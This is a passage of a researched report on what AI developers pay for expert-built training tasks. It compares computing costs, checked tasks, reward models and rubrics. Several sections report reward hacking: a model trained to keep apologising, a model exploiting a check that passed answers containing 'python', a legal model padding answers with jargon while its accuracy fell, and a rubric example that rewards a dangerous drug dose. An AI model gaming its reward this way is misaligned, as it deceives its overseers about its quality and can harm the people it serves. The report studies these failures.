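Most sales are private, so the best public evidence on prices comes from Barber and Denain's interviews. Two Chinese articles from November 2026, one from Huxiu and one from Z Finance, add newer figures. They count as one source because Z Finance took its prices from the reporters who wrote the Huxiu article.

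| What the developer buys | Price | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One task, usual range | $200 to $2,000 | Barber and Denain |
| One very complex software task (rare) | up to $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| One item with a record of real user behaviour, in China | 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) | Huxiu |
| One item with a complete record of a workplace task, in China | about 10,000 yuan (about $1,480) | Huxiu |

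The programming task in the illustration falls within the usual price range, and the legal task is somewhat above it. For the cheapest tasks, a $200 price leaves $78 for writing and review, assuming the same acceptance rate and vendor's share. That pays for 78 minutes of a programmer's time at $60 an hour, or 33 minutes of a lawyer's at $140. A lawyer can't write a serious legal task in 33 minutes, let alone have a second lawyer solve it. A task at that price is probably simple, partly automated, written by someone with a lower hourly rate, or sold to several customers.

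The Chinese prices are harder to compare because some of this material is a by-product of software people were already using, so the price needn't cover any expert's time. For expert work, Huxiu reports that vendors base their quotes on the experts' usual pay for similar work and the hours needed. Scoring criteria add to the price, and some tasks have more than a hundred of them.

A single contract usually covers many tasks. A researcher at a newer lab told Barber and Denain of contracts worth $300,000 to $500,000, which would buy between about 120 and 720 tasks at the prices in the illustration. Others described contracts worth seven figures or more per quarter. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) describes a result that Mercor published for one batch of tasks. Mercor trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model on 1,928 tasks prepared by specialists, and the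 share of problems the model solved on its first try in a separate 480-task test rose from 16.1% to 27.3%. At $200 to $2,000 each, the training tasks would have cost between about $390,000 and $3.9 million. Mercor sells such tasks, so it had reason to publish a case that went well.

Figures for labour are rarer than prices. Dagher (2026) writes in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that Mercor had 256 professionals, averaging nearly 13 years' experience, spend five to ten days building simulated companies for one evaluation suite. If each worked eight hours a day, the total was between 10,000 and 20,000 hours. At Mercor's average rate of about $85 an hour, their pay would come to between $0.9 million and $1.7 million, though former McKinsey or Morgan Stanley employees probably cost more than the average.

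Checking a large collection also takes a lot of work. ExpertEval, a set of medical, financial and legal cases from the Chinese company UniPat, has 3,213 cases with about 22 scoring criteria each, according to Huxiu. A reviewer who spent one minute on each criterion would need almost 1,200 hours to go through them all once, not counting any time spent solving the cases.

This helps explain why Barber and Denain's interviewees saw quality control as the main obstacle to growth. One founder said finding experts isn't especially hard, but managing them and checking their work is. Another said the only limit on the company's revenue was how fast it could produce tasks of the required quality. A vendor can recruit a thousand more lawyers by spending more on advertising, but it then needs more people who can tell good legal tasks from bad ones, and those people could be writing tasks themselves.

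### Exclusive and shared tasks

The price of a task also depends on who else may buy it. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost about four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. In an article carried by Huxiu, Mercor vice-president Chirag Mahapatra explained that a vendor designs some datasets with a developer for that developer alone, but can deliver others to several customers, which spreads the cost of the experts, software and review across several orders.

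Suppose the $2,510 legal task is exclusive, and the vendor would sell a shared version for 4.5 times less, or about $560. The vendor pays the contractors about $1,630 either way. Three sales at the shared price just cover that pay, and nearly all the revenue from further sales is margin. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk calls resold datasets data vendors' most profitable product.

A model learns just as much from a task that competitors also have, but developers pay for exclusivity because they want an ability that other models lack, or because competitors can tell from an order where the developer's model is weak. According to Kourabi and Patel, Anthropic is often the first customer of new environment companies and gives them exclusive contracts. Shared tasks make more sense for a developer that is trying to catch up, and they save time and money. EconoTimes cites a Forbes report that ready-made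 data may shorten the time Chinese labs spend testing training methods.

Only about half a dozen companies buy this material in bulk, so a vendor of shared tasks soon runs out of customers, and Chinese developers are obvious candidates. Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. Two entrepreneurs said they got the figure from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. In November 2026, ChinaTalk reported that Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba, according to data it had reviewed. Later that month, The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reported that Mercor would open an office in Asia in 2027 and seek more customers there, including Chinese developers.

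In early December the founders of micro1 and Scale AI publicly criticised Mercor for these sales. According to rb.ru's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* (2026), which relays a Forbes report, they accused Mercor of selling China the training data of OpenAI and Anthropic. Mercor's chief executive confirmed that the company has Chinese customers, said they bring in less than 1% of its revenue, and denied helping anyone copy the American companies' models. Micro1 competes with Mercor for American customers and would gain if they left Mercor.

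The accusation is much more serious if the data was exclusive. If OpenAI paid four or five times the shared price for exclusive access to a set of tasks, selling them to Alibaba would take away that exclusivity. Selling a standard dataset to both would be ordinary business. ChinaTalk pointed out that vendors may also adapt an environment they built for one customer and sell the new version to another, which is a grey area. The public reports don't establish which of these Mercor did.

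Dagher wants the US government to bar direct sales of custom training data to listed Chinese developers, and treats the premium for exclusivity as evidence of how valuable it is to keep such data from others. A ban would also affect prices in the US. If six customers share the $1,630 that the contractors earn for the legal task, each has to contribute at least $272, or $544 if only three customers remain. If Mercor's 1% figure is right, its loss would be small, at $30 million of the $3 billion in annualized revenue that Sacra estimates. Most of the $500 million would then be going to other vendors. ChinaTalk named nine companies in connection with work for Chinese labs, including Surge AI, Turing and Invisible, but did not establish that all of them had sold environments.

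## Why does a task that a program can check teach more per dollar?

A task with an automatic check is expensive to produce, but the developer can then score any number of attempts at very little cost. If people grade the attempts instead, the developer pays for every one.

### The cost of scoring an attempt

Suppose a developer uses one task in five training runs, with 64 attempts in each, which makes 320 attempts. A person who takes ten minutes to grade an attempt at $60 an hour costs $10 each time, or $3,200 in all. If an engineer writes a check for $300 instead, the cost is

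$$\text{cost per attempt} = \frac{\text{cost of writing the check}}{\text{number of attempts}} + \text{running cost} = \frac{300}{320} + \text{running cost} \approx \$0.94 + \text{running cost}$$

Leaving aside the running cost, the check has paid for itself after 30 attempts, less than halfway through the first run.

Running a checker usually costs little. Software tests need a little computing time. A model judge with a rubric needs more, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of grading 1,000 answers to medical questions at between $0.08 and $133.20, depending on the judge. The most expensive judge would add about 13 cents per attempt.

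Human grading is impractical in a large training run. The 5.3 million attempts in DeepSeek's R1-Zero run took 198 hours, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports a computing cost of $202,000. If a person took 15 seconds to check each mathematics answer against a key, grading at $60 an hour would have cost about $1.3 million, and more than 100 people would have had to work around the clock to keep up.

The $300 may also fall as models learn to write checks themselves. In an experiment in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an AI agent reached 70% of the quality of an expert-built check in 5% of the time, though it struggled to find the design choices that mattered most. *Veritas* (2026) presents a system for generating checks, since most tasks collected from real use come without a check. On one set of command-line tasks, the generated checks mostly erred by rejecting correct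 work, while the official checks more often accepted wrong work.

### Why reward models lose accuracy during training

A reward model also reuses human work, so reuse can't fully explain why a task that a program can check teaches more per dollar. But unlike a program's checks, a reward model's scores become less accurate as training goes on.

Training pushes the language model toward whatever answers the reward model scores highest. These can include kinds of answer that nobody judged, where the reward model is more likely to be wrong. In an example from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, and the language model kept apologising until training collapsed.

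Researchers call this over-optimisation, and the classic measurement of it comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments would have cost too much for their experiment, so a large reward model stood in for the people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The small model's score kept rising, but the large model's score, which counted as the truth, rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the true gain fitted this formula:

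$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $d$ measures how far the language model's answers have moved from where they started. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted to the data. Under this formula, the gain falls to zero when $d$ reaches about 2.7 times its value at the peak.

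More human judgments help, but the developer has to keep paying people for them. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons made a difference, but training on the same ones four times did not. Developers can also collect new judgments on the changed model's answers and retrain the reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that this slows over-optimisation but that the gains shrink with each round.

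The returns on that spending diminish very quickly, according to the most recent measurements. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the best true score that each reward model made possible. The gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If that pattern continued, achieving the same gain again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. A plain logarithm fits some of the data almost as well and would put the number at 150 million. At $1.30 per comparison, a price discussed below, that would cost between $195 million and $1.6 billion. Both estimates extrapolate far beyond the tested range, and this study also used a large model in place of people. It selected or reweighted a fixed model's answers instead of training the model.

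DeepSeek's experience also supports this. In one run that used a reward model, the reward kept rising while the model being trained got worse at programming contests. The company therefore used preference rewards only in R1's last 400 steps of reinforcement learning.

Automatic checks for mathematics hold up better. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared several ways of scoring the same kind of training. After about 450 steps, scores from a small model trained specially for checking began to diverge from the true scores, and the run eventually collapsed. Scores from a rule-based program stayed close to the true scores throughout.

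The likely reason is that programs and model judges make different kinds of mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of scoring errors. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based program rejected 10.4% of correct answers, often because of an unexpected format, but accepted no wrong ones. A model judge accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers. Rejecting some correct answers mostly slows training, but accepting wrong ones is much more dangerous if the model can learn how to trigger the error. In one experiment, reversing the scores on 40% of the questions lowered the final result only from 76% to 72%. In another, researchers made the check wrongly pass answers that contained the word "python", and accuracy fell from 86% to below 1%.

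Programs can be unreliable checkers too, since weak software tests accept wrong code, and model judges can be useful. Plesner and colleagues trained small models on medical, legal and financial tasks with a range of judges, and a cheap one came within about one point of the best on average. (Some of them work for Handshake AI, which sells training data and benefits if tasks with rubrics are cheap to use.) The quality of the judge still matters, though. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained with a weak judge stopped improving at step 200, while one trained with a stronger judge improved until the end of training.

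In legal work, a poor scoring method can make a model seem to improve while it gets worse. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose training score rose while its accuracy on 320 test examples fell by 43 percentage points. The model's answers grew longer and used more citations and legal jargon.

### What the same money buys

Suppose a developer has $3,000 to hire programmers at $60 an hour, which buys 50 hours of work. A demonstration takes two hours, a comparison takes 20 minutes because the programmer has to study two answers, and a checked task takes ten hours, five to write the problem and five to write its check. The model again attempts each checked task 320 times.

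| What the developer buys | Quantity | What the model learns from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrations | 25 | 25 worked solutions |
| Preference comparisons | 150 | 150 verdicts, which a reward model can extend |
| Checked tasks | 5 | 1,600 scored attempts |

The quantities in the last column aren't directly comparable. A demonstration contains every step of a solution, while a pass-or-fail result gives at most one bit of information, and only about 0.14 bits on average when the pass rate is 2%. If the model never succeeds, one demonstration teaches it more than all 1,600 failures. Five tasks also cover a much narrower range of problems than 25 demonstrations.

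This is why developers still buy demonstrations. One person told Barber and Denain that demonstrations suit work where a good solution is fairly easy to produce but a reliable check is hard to build. A founder they interviewed had seen more interest in demonstrations from labs that were behind, partly because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up.

A model that learns by imitation is limited to the standard of the people it copies, so raising that standard means paying for better people. A model that learns from a program's checks can keep any method that works, including one the task's author wouldn't have thought of. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way, and it scored well above the average human competitor on the mathematics contest DeepSeek used to test it.

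A program that checks answers can also help produce demonstrations. DeepSeek had a partly trained model attempt problems many times and kept the correct attempts, which gave it about 600,000 worked solutions for the next stage of training. Most of the selection used checks based on rules or reference answers. If people had written that many solutions at two hours each and $60 an hour, the work would have cost $72 million.

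Ordinary preference comparisons are much cheaper than the programmers' verdicts in the table. Banerjee and colleagues estimate about $1.30 each, based on what crowd workers cost in an earlier project. But in their experiments, 769 human comparisons, about $1,000 worth, barely changed the models' helpfulness. One model got worse at summarizing. A strong judge preferred its summaries to the reference ones 41% of the time before training, but only 20% after 230 comparisons. It took about 6,000 comparisons, or $7,800, to get back to the starting point. Model-generated comparisons cost one or two cents each and did at least as well at every budget where the team tried both.

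### Wei's and Karpathy's accounts of verifiability

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei made a general claim about the advantage of checkable tasks. Some work, such as solving a sudoku, is much easier to check than to do. But checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can invent a diet in a minute that would take years to test.

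People can often make checking easier by doing some of the work in advance, such as writing an answer key for a mathematics problem or a set of tests for a program. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that a model checking a factual answer on its own needs essentially the same knowledge as a model giving one, so checking brings little benefit. If people supply an answer key, a simple program can check the answer instead.

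Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five properties that make a task easy to train on: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score closely follows the real quality (low noise), and the score can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Four kinds of work compare like this:

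| Property | Bug fix | Tax return | Contract negotiation | Lesson plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed truth | Mostly | Mostly, with some grey areas | No, it depends on the client's priorities | Only in part, since good teachers disagree |
| Speed | Seconds to minutes | Seconds, with a correct return to compare | Months or years before some clauses matter | Weeks, if the measure is what pupils learn |
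| Scale | Thousands at once | Thousands at once | Only with simulated opponents | A new class for every attempt |
| Low noise | Yes, if the tests are thorough | Yes, if the correct return really is correct | No, the other side's position affects the result | No, classes and teachers differ |
| Graded reward | Share of tests passed | Share of entries correct | Value of the terms | Pupils' test scores |

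An expert's hourly rate can be a poor guide to the cost of training, as the tax return and the lesson plan show. Suppose an accountant charges $120 an hour and needs five hours to prepare a correct return. A program can compare all 320 attempts with that return, so the accountant's work costs $600, or $1.88 per attempt. A teacher who charges $40 an hour and spends ten minutes scoring each of 320 lesson plans costs $2,133, or $6.67 per attempt. That is more than three times the accountant's total, even though the teacher's hourly rate is a third as high.

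The developer could cut the cost by having the teacher write a rubric and a model apply it, but the disagreement between teachers would remain. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) argues that when people disagree about the right answer, no fixed check can be fully accurate, and their disagreement adds noise to a reward based on their preferences. A developer could also automate the scoring of a negotiation by giving two models secret priorities and scoring the deal they reach, but success against a model may not carry over to a human lawyer with a difficult client.

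Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in *Verifiability* in November 2025, saying that progress on a task depends on how well an AI can practise it. The environment has to be resettable, so that the model can start again; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score each one. Wei's properties mostly describe the scoring, while Karpathy's also cover the attempt itself. A model can restart a software project from its original state in moments, but it can't restart a real negotiation, because the other side remembers the last offer. For tasks that a model can't practise like this, Karpathy expects progress to depend on imitation, which he considers weaker, or on skills carrying over from other training.

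### Is it a law?

Wei's claim is better read as a tendency than as a law. He supports it by noting that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he adds that nearly all the popular benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties, and that benchmarks without them would struggle to become popular. If researchers rarely build benchmarks for skills like lesson planning, a list of solved benchmarks can't show that AI is learning those skills more slowly.

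A fairer test would measure both kinds of skill in the same way, for example by asking people which of two models' answers they prefer. OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o this way, and people preferred o1's answers in mathematics and coding but not in some language tasks. This result fits the claim, but it doesn't show that verifiability was the cause, since OpenAI also chose what to train on.

The second half of the law is nearly true by definition, because it sets no deadline and a defender can always reply that any easily checked task AI fails at wasn't solvable. Alperen Keles tests the law with the example of splitting a large number into its prime factors. Anyone can check an answer by multiplying the factors, but a wrong answer doesn't show how to improve. Keles concludes that a check must also reveal progress, which is close to Wei's fifth property.

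Whether a check reveals progress depends partly on the model. A 2026 post, *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, describes asking successive OpenAI models to reproduce an experiment. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed when judged only as right or wrong, but the number of requirements met, out of 14, had been rising since GPT-3.5. In 2023 the task would have looked unsuitable for this kind of training, because the attempts were so poor that a check could hardly have distinguished between them. A task can therefore become more verifiable as models improve, or when an expert divides it into parts that a program can score.

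Models don't improve equally at every task a program can check. Between DeepSeek's V3 and R1, the score on the mathematics contest rose from 39% to 80%. On SWE-bench Verified, which also uses tests for scoring, it rose only from 42% to 49%. DeepSeek had used automatic checks mainly on contest-style problems, not on repairs to large software projects. A check makes training possible, but the developer still has to build the tasks and run the training. Karpathy seems to agree. In an April 2026 talk quoted in Philipp Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, he said that users depend on whatever the labs "happen to put into the mix".

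Developers choose training tasks based on demand as well as on how easily a program can check them. Helen Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, gives the example of a poem that must meet a list of constraints. A program can check such a poem far more easily than a design for a chemical reaction, but few people need poems like that, so developers don't seem to have focused on them. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs look for work that is both valuable and quantifiable, and expected rapid growth in tasks such as expense reports and customer records.

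## Is expert work a large cost next to computing power?

AI developers probably spend between a twentieth and a third as much on buying training material as on research computing (computing for experiments and training, but not for serving customers). Published estimates range much more widely, from a twentieth to more than three times as much, mainly because they count different things.

### Why the estimates conflict

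The highest figures come from Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. They compared the total 2024 revenue of Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and other data vendors with the computing cost of training leading models released that year, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The vendors' revenue was about 3.1 times the computing cost.

At $100 per example, human labelling would have cost far more than computing for two models with published training details. The Chinese company MiniMax trained its M1 model on about 140,000 samples, using $500,000 of computing. If people had labelled every sample, the labels would have cost $14 million, 28 times as much as the computing. SkyRL-SQL, which turns questions into database queries, needed 600 annotated examples and $360 of computing. At the same price per example, the annotations would have cost $60,000,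 167 times as much as the computing.

Barber and Denain conclude the opposite, that spending on computing will far exceed spending on environments. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Barber and Denain compare this with OpenAI's spending on research computing, projected at about $19 billion for 2026. The first figure is about 5% of the second.

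Most of the disagreement comes from what each side counts as computing. Zhu and Kang count only the final training run, the one that produces the released model. Developers also pay for experiments, for generating synthetic data and for training models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 9.6% of research computing at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. These are rough figures, since the researchers had to infer the cost of each run from hardware prices and efficiency. If OpenAI's share held across the industry, Zhu and Kang's ratio would become

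$$3.1 \times 0.096 \approx 0.30$$

So the vendors' revenue would have been about 30% of spending on research computing. Using MiniMax's share instead would raise the estimate to 70%, but OpenAI spent 35 times as much on research computing as MiniMax did, so OpenAI's share is a better guide to the industry's total.

The same correction matters for M1. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing in the year to September 2025, some of it on video models, so $14 million of labels would have been about a tenth of the total. Zhu and Kang point out that their conclusion would hold even if the price of a label were off by a factor of ten. At $3.57 each, M1's labels would have matched the $500,000. But MiniMax didn't publish what it paid for its data, and the estimate assumes that people, rather than another model, labelled every sample.

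Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, largely because of Mercor, while computing costs grew by a factor of 1.3. But Mercor was too small to have raised the total that much. Its annualized revenue was only $34.6 million at the end of 2024, according to Sacra, while Scale AI's revenue for the year was about $870 million. The 88-fold figure looks more like an average of the vendors' growth rates, which would be a poor guide to total labelling costs.

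Barber and Denain's comparison probably understates the cost of expert work relative to computing. It measures the $1 billion Anthropic considered spending on environments against a larger company's spending on computing, and it leaves out demonstrations, preference comparisons and other material. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing in 2025, and $1 billion would be 24% of that. However, much of the year Anthropic was planning for fell in 2026, when its computing bill was far higher, and public reports don't show whether it spent the money.

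### What the 2026 figures add

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Michael Parekh's *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"* (2026) reports from the filing that the company spent 48 cents on computing and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in the second quarter. Revenue was $11.6 billion, so the company spent about $5.6 billion in those three months, including the cost of serving customers. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing of all kinds in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

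Sacra estimates that Mercor's revenue was running at $3 billion a year in October. The Information reported that makers of foundation models provided 91% of its revenue in the first half of the year. If that share still held in October, they were paying Mercor about $2.7 billion a year, or 4% of the roughly $72 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic spend on computing. OpenAI projects spending $50 billion on computing, including $19 billion (38%) for research. If Anthropic's research share is the same, Mercor's sales to model makers would be about 10% of the two companies' research computing. Mercor is only one vendor, so total spending on data is higher, but it also sells to Google DeepMind and others, whose computing these percentages leave out.

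Only part of that money pays for expertise. Mercor keeps about a third of it and expects its gross margin to reach 56% in 2030, according to 茄子. Contractors would then get less than half of what developers pay.

PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* says OpenAI forecast spending $500 million on acquiring training data "this year", and less later. The documents may date from 2024, when $500 million would have been 10% of OpenAI's spending on research computing. It would be under 6% of the 2025 training costs given in The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*, and under 3% of those for 2026. The $500 million may include licences for existing text, such as OpenAI's deal with News Corp for more than $250 million over five years. Mercor's growth makes the forecast of falling costs look doubtful, at least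 for expert work.

The accounts of the two Chinese companies show the most they could have spent on purchased data. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax spent $142 million on research computing and $86 million on everything except computing and staff, by Epoch AI's breakdown. In the first half of the year, Z.ai spent $183 million and $48 million on the same categories. The smaller sums include other expenses besides purchased data, so the data cost at most 61% as much as research computing at MiniMax and 26% at Z.ai, and probably much less.

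The price of expert work may still matter when it is a small share of the budget, because a developer who avoids expensive tasks also spends little on experts. When a developer decides whether to buy a particular task, it is more useful to compare the task's price with the cost of the computing the model will use to practise it.

### Mechanize's case for expensive tasks

In August 2025, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu argued in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. They wrote for Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks and would benefit if customers agreed.

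A developer with a fixed budget can buy many cheap tasks or fewer, better ones. Mechanize's argument for the better ones starts from the length of an attempt. A typical attempt at a SWE-bench Verified problem used about 20,000 tokens, while the most advanced training tasks already needed around 100,000. Attempts had been getting five times longer each year, so the essay projected 500,000 tokens a year later. It priced these at $15 per million, which was what xAI charged customers for the output of its Grok 4 model. With 64 attempts, one training run costs

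$$500{,}000 \times \frac{15}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 64 = 480 \text{ dollars per task}$$

If the developer uses the task in five runs, the computing costs $2,400. With 100,000 tokens, it costs $480, which fits the essay's claim that spending much less than $500 on a task was already inefficient.

Tasks and computing are complements, meaning each is worth more when there is enough of the other. Suppose a developer can buy a task for $100 or a better one for $1,000. If the developer also spends $2,400 on computing, the better task raises the total cost from $2,500 to $3,400, so it is worth buying if the model learns at least 36% more from it. If the developer spends only $100 on computing, the better task raises the total from $200 to $1,100, and the model would have to learn at least 5.5 times as much.

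### How much computing does a task really use?

The $2,400 depends heavily on its assumptions, and several of them look high for a typical task.

| Change to Mechanize's assumptions | Computing per task |
| --- | --- |
| No change | $2,400 |
| Count the cost of computing, assuming a 70% margin in the sale price | $720 |
| 16 attempts per run instead of 64 | $600 |
| 100,000 tokens per attempt instead of 500,000 | $480 |
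| Two runs instead of five | $960 |
| All four of these changes | $14 |
| 2 million tokens per attempt, with no other change | $9,600 |

Mechanize uses the sale price because a developer that spends computing on training gives up the chance to sell it. This is reasonable if the developer has to turn customers away, but if it has spare capacity or can rent more, the cost of the computing is a better measure. R&D World cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models had risen from 38% to more than 70% by May 2026, which would put the cost below 30% of the sale price. xAI's margin on Grok 4 may have been different. However, the calculation covers only the tokens the model generates, and updating its weights takes additional computing.

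The essay attributes the 64 attempts to DeepSeek-R1, but the R1-Zero run used 16 per question. Still, 64 is realistic for hard tasks, because some buyers accept tasks with low pass rates. The number of runs is harder to judge. Small research runs increase it, but rapid model improvement reduces it by soon making the task too easy.

In an online discussion of how much developers should spend on environments, one critic estimated that a long attempt at a task costs $0.10 to $1 in computing, compared with $7.50 based on Mechanize's figures. The critic argued that many training tasks are short and that the sale price can easily be three times the cost. With 100 to 1,000 attempts over the life of a task, computing would cost between $10 and $1,000. Another participant replied that hard software tasks often run to millions of tokens, which would raise the cost. Both may be right, because a training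 run can mix short exercises with a few very long projects.

The critic also expected developers to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on the computing used to train models in them. A company can quickly order more computing from an established industry, but it can't expand the production of good tasks nearly as fast. Unlike the argument about tokens, this objection holds even if $2,400 is right, because nothing in Mechanize's argument requires a developer to spend a similar amount on the task itself.

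A simple model from economics shows why. Suppose the result of training depends on task quality $D$ and computing $K$ like this:

$$Y = D^{a} K^{b}$$

If $D$ and $K$ each have a constant price per unit, the best way to divide a budget is to spend $a/b$ times as much on tasks as on computing. Spending on the two then grows in proportion, as Mechanize predicts, but $a/b$ could be 1 or 1/10. If it is 1/10, a task that uses $2,400 of computing justifies a price of only $240.

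Nobody outside the AI companies knows the ratio of spending on expert work to spending on computing. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026) argue in *The Economics of AI Training Data* that economists should treat data as a separate input to production, alongside capital (which includes computing), labour and technology. They find that data and computing are complements but also partial substitutes, because a developer can use computing to generate synthetic data. Nobody has measured how easily one can replace the other, or how much that varies by field. To estimate this directly, researchers would want to know what data each company used, how well its models performed and how much revenue they brought in, which companies don't publish.

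### Did task prices rise as predicted?

The available prices are mostly below Mechanize's forecast. The usual range of $200 to $2,000 dates from around the start of 2026, and the highest Chinese price per item that Huxiu reported in November was about $1,480. A few thousand dollars may be normal for the hardest tasks, but these figures don't show that it has become typical. American prices from late 2026 could change that assessment.

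Huxiu also reports that model developers have begun to calculate the return on their data purchases and to buy more cautiously. An order of 10,000 records of user behaviour would cost 10 to 30 million yuan, or about $1.5 to $4.4 million. For a company the size of MiniMax, that is 1 to 3% of nine months' spending on research computing, which is enough to give it a reason to avoid bad batches.

The prediction that spending on data and computing would grow together has been more accurate. Mercor's annualized revenue roughly quadrupled in the first ten months of 2026. Anthropic's quarterly computing costs also quadrupled in the year to the second quarter, and OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 is about triple that for 2025. Mercor may have grown partly by taking customers from other vendors, so its revenue growth could overstate the growth in total data spending.

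### How computing changes the price gap between skills

More computing per task makes expensive expert work easier to justify. In the worked example of task costs, the legal task cost $2,510 and the programming task $690, a ratio of 3.6. If the model also uses $2,400 of computing on each, the totals are $4,910 and $3,090, and the ratio falls to 1.6. With $9,600 of computing each, the legal task costs only 18% more. The lower price of programmers would then give a developer much less reason to choose programming.

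Total spending on training will probably keep rising. OpenAI expects its training expenses to reach nearly $440 billion by the end of the decade, according to The Decoder. But computing per task will grow only if the number of tasks grows more slowly than spending.

Computing costs can also differ between skills. If a model answers the legal question in 20,000 tokens, its 320 attempts cost $96 at Mechanize's price, and the legal task costs $2,606 in total. A programming task with attempts of 500,000 tokens costs $3,090 in total. The developer therefore pays less to train on the legal task, even though that task is more than three times as expensive to buy.

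## Can scoring guides and synthetic data reduce the expert hours needed?

Rubrics and synthetic data can both save a lot of expert time, but mainly on routine work. A model can grade hundreds of attempts against one lawyer's criteria, and it can produce an ordinary preference comparison for a cent or two. An expert still has to define what a good answer is. If a rubric leaves out something important, training on it can make the model's answers worse.

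### How a rubric scores an answer

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give an example from medicine. A man weighing 65 kg has severe metabolic acidosis, which means his blood is dangerously acidic, and the question is how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq, a measure of the dose). The reference answer recommends only about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. OpenAI's GPT-4o turned this answer into seven criteria and labelled each one by importance, and the researchers assigned a weight to each label. The score is

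$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{total weight of the criteria the answer meets}}{\text{total weight of all criteria}}$$

Suppose one answer calculates the 780 mEq correctly and recommends giving all of it. Another recommends 150 mEq and explains the danger of giving more, but doesn't show a calculation.

| Criterion | Weight | Full-dose answer | Safe-dose answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
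| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation, then lowers the dose for safety | 0.7 | First half only | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Says the acidosis is severe and calls for caution | 0.3 | First half only | No |
| Avoids the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | No | Yes |

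The weights add up to 5.3. A strict judge gives the full-dose answer 1.7/5.3, or 0.32, and the safe-dose answer 2.6/5.3, or 0.49. A lenient judge that accepts the two half-met criteria gives the full-dose answer 2.7/5.3, or 0.51. The dangerous answer then scores higher than the safe one, and training would make the model more likely to recommend the full dose.

Rubrics are attractive because experts don't have to mark the attempts. For the earlier legal task, lawyers would need 53 hours to mark 320 attempts, at a cost of about $7,500. The most expensive AI judge that Plesner and colleagues priced would mark them for about $43.

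### Do model judges agree with experts?

HealthBench, which OpenAI built to test models on health questions, has the best-known expert rubrics. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create its 5,000 conversations, which span 49 languages and 26 specialties. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation. OpenAI used its GPT-4.1 as the judge and found that it agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other.

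Doctors disagree fairly often, so that isn't a very demanding standard. OpenAI's validation data contains 29,511 judgments of whether an answer meets a criterion, each labeled by two to five doctors. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that doctors' agreement with one another was 0.672, on a scale where 1 is perfect, while a judge based on Google's Gemma model reached 0.698. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, two doctors marked the same 911 items, and their scores for the same answer differed by 0.235 on average, where 1 is full marks. These doctors were applying criteria someone else had written. They would probably disagree more about which criteria to include, and when only one doctor writes a rubric, the model is trained on that doctor's view.

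Judges also differ in strictness. The Gemma judge was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for a single conversation and stricter on general ones, so no simple correction makes their scores comparable.

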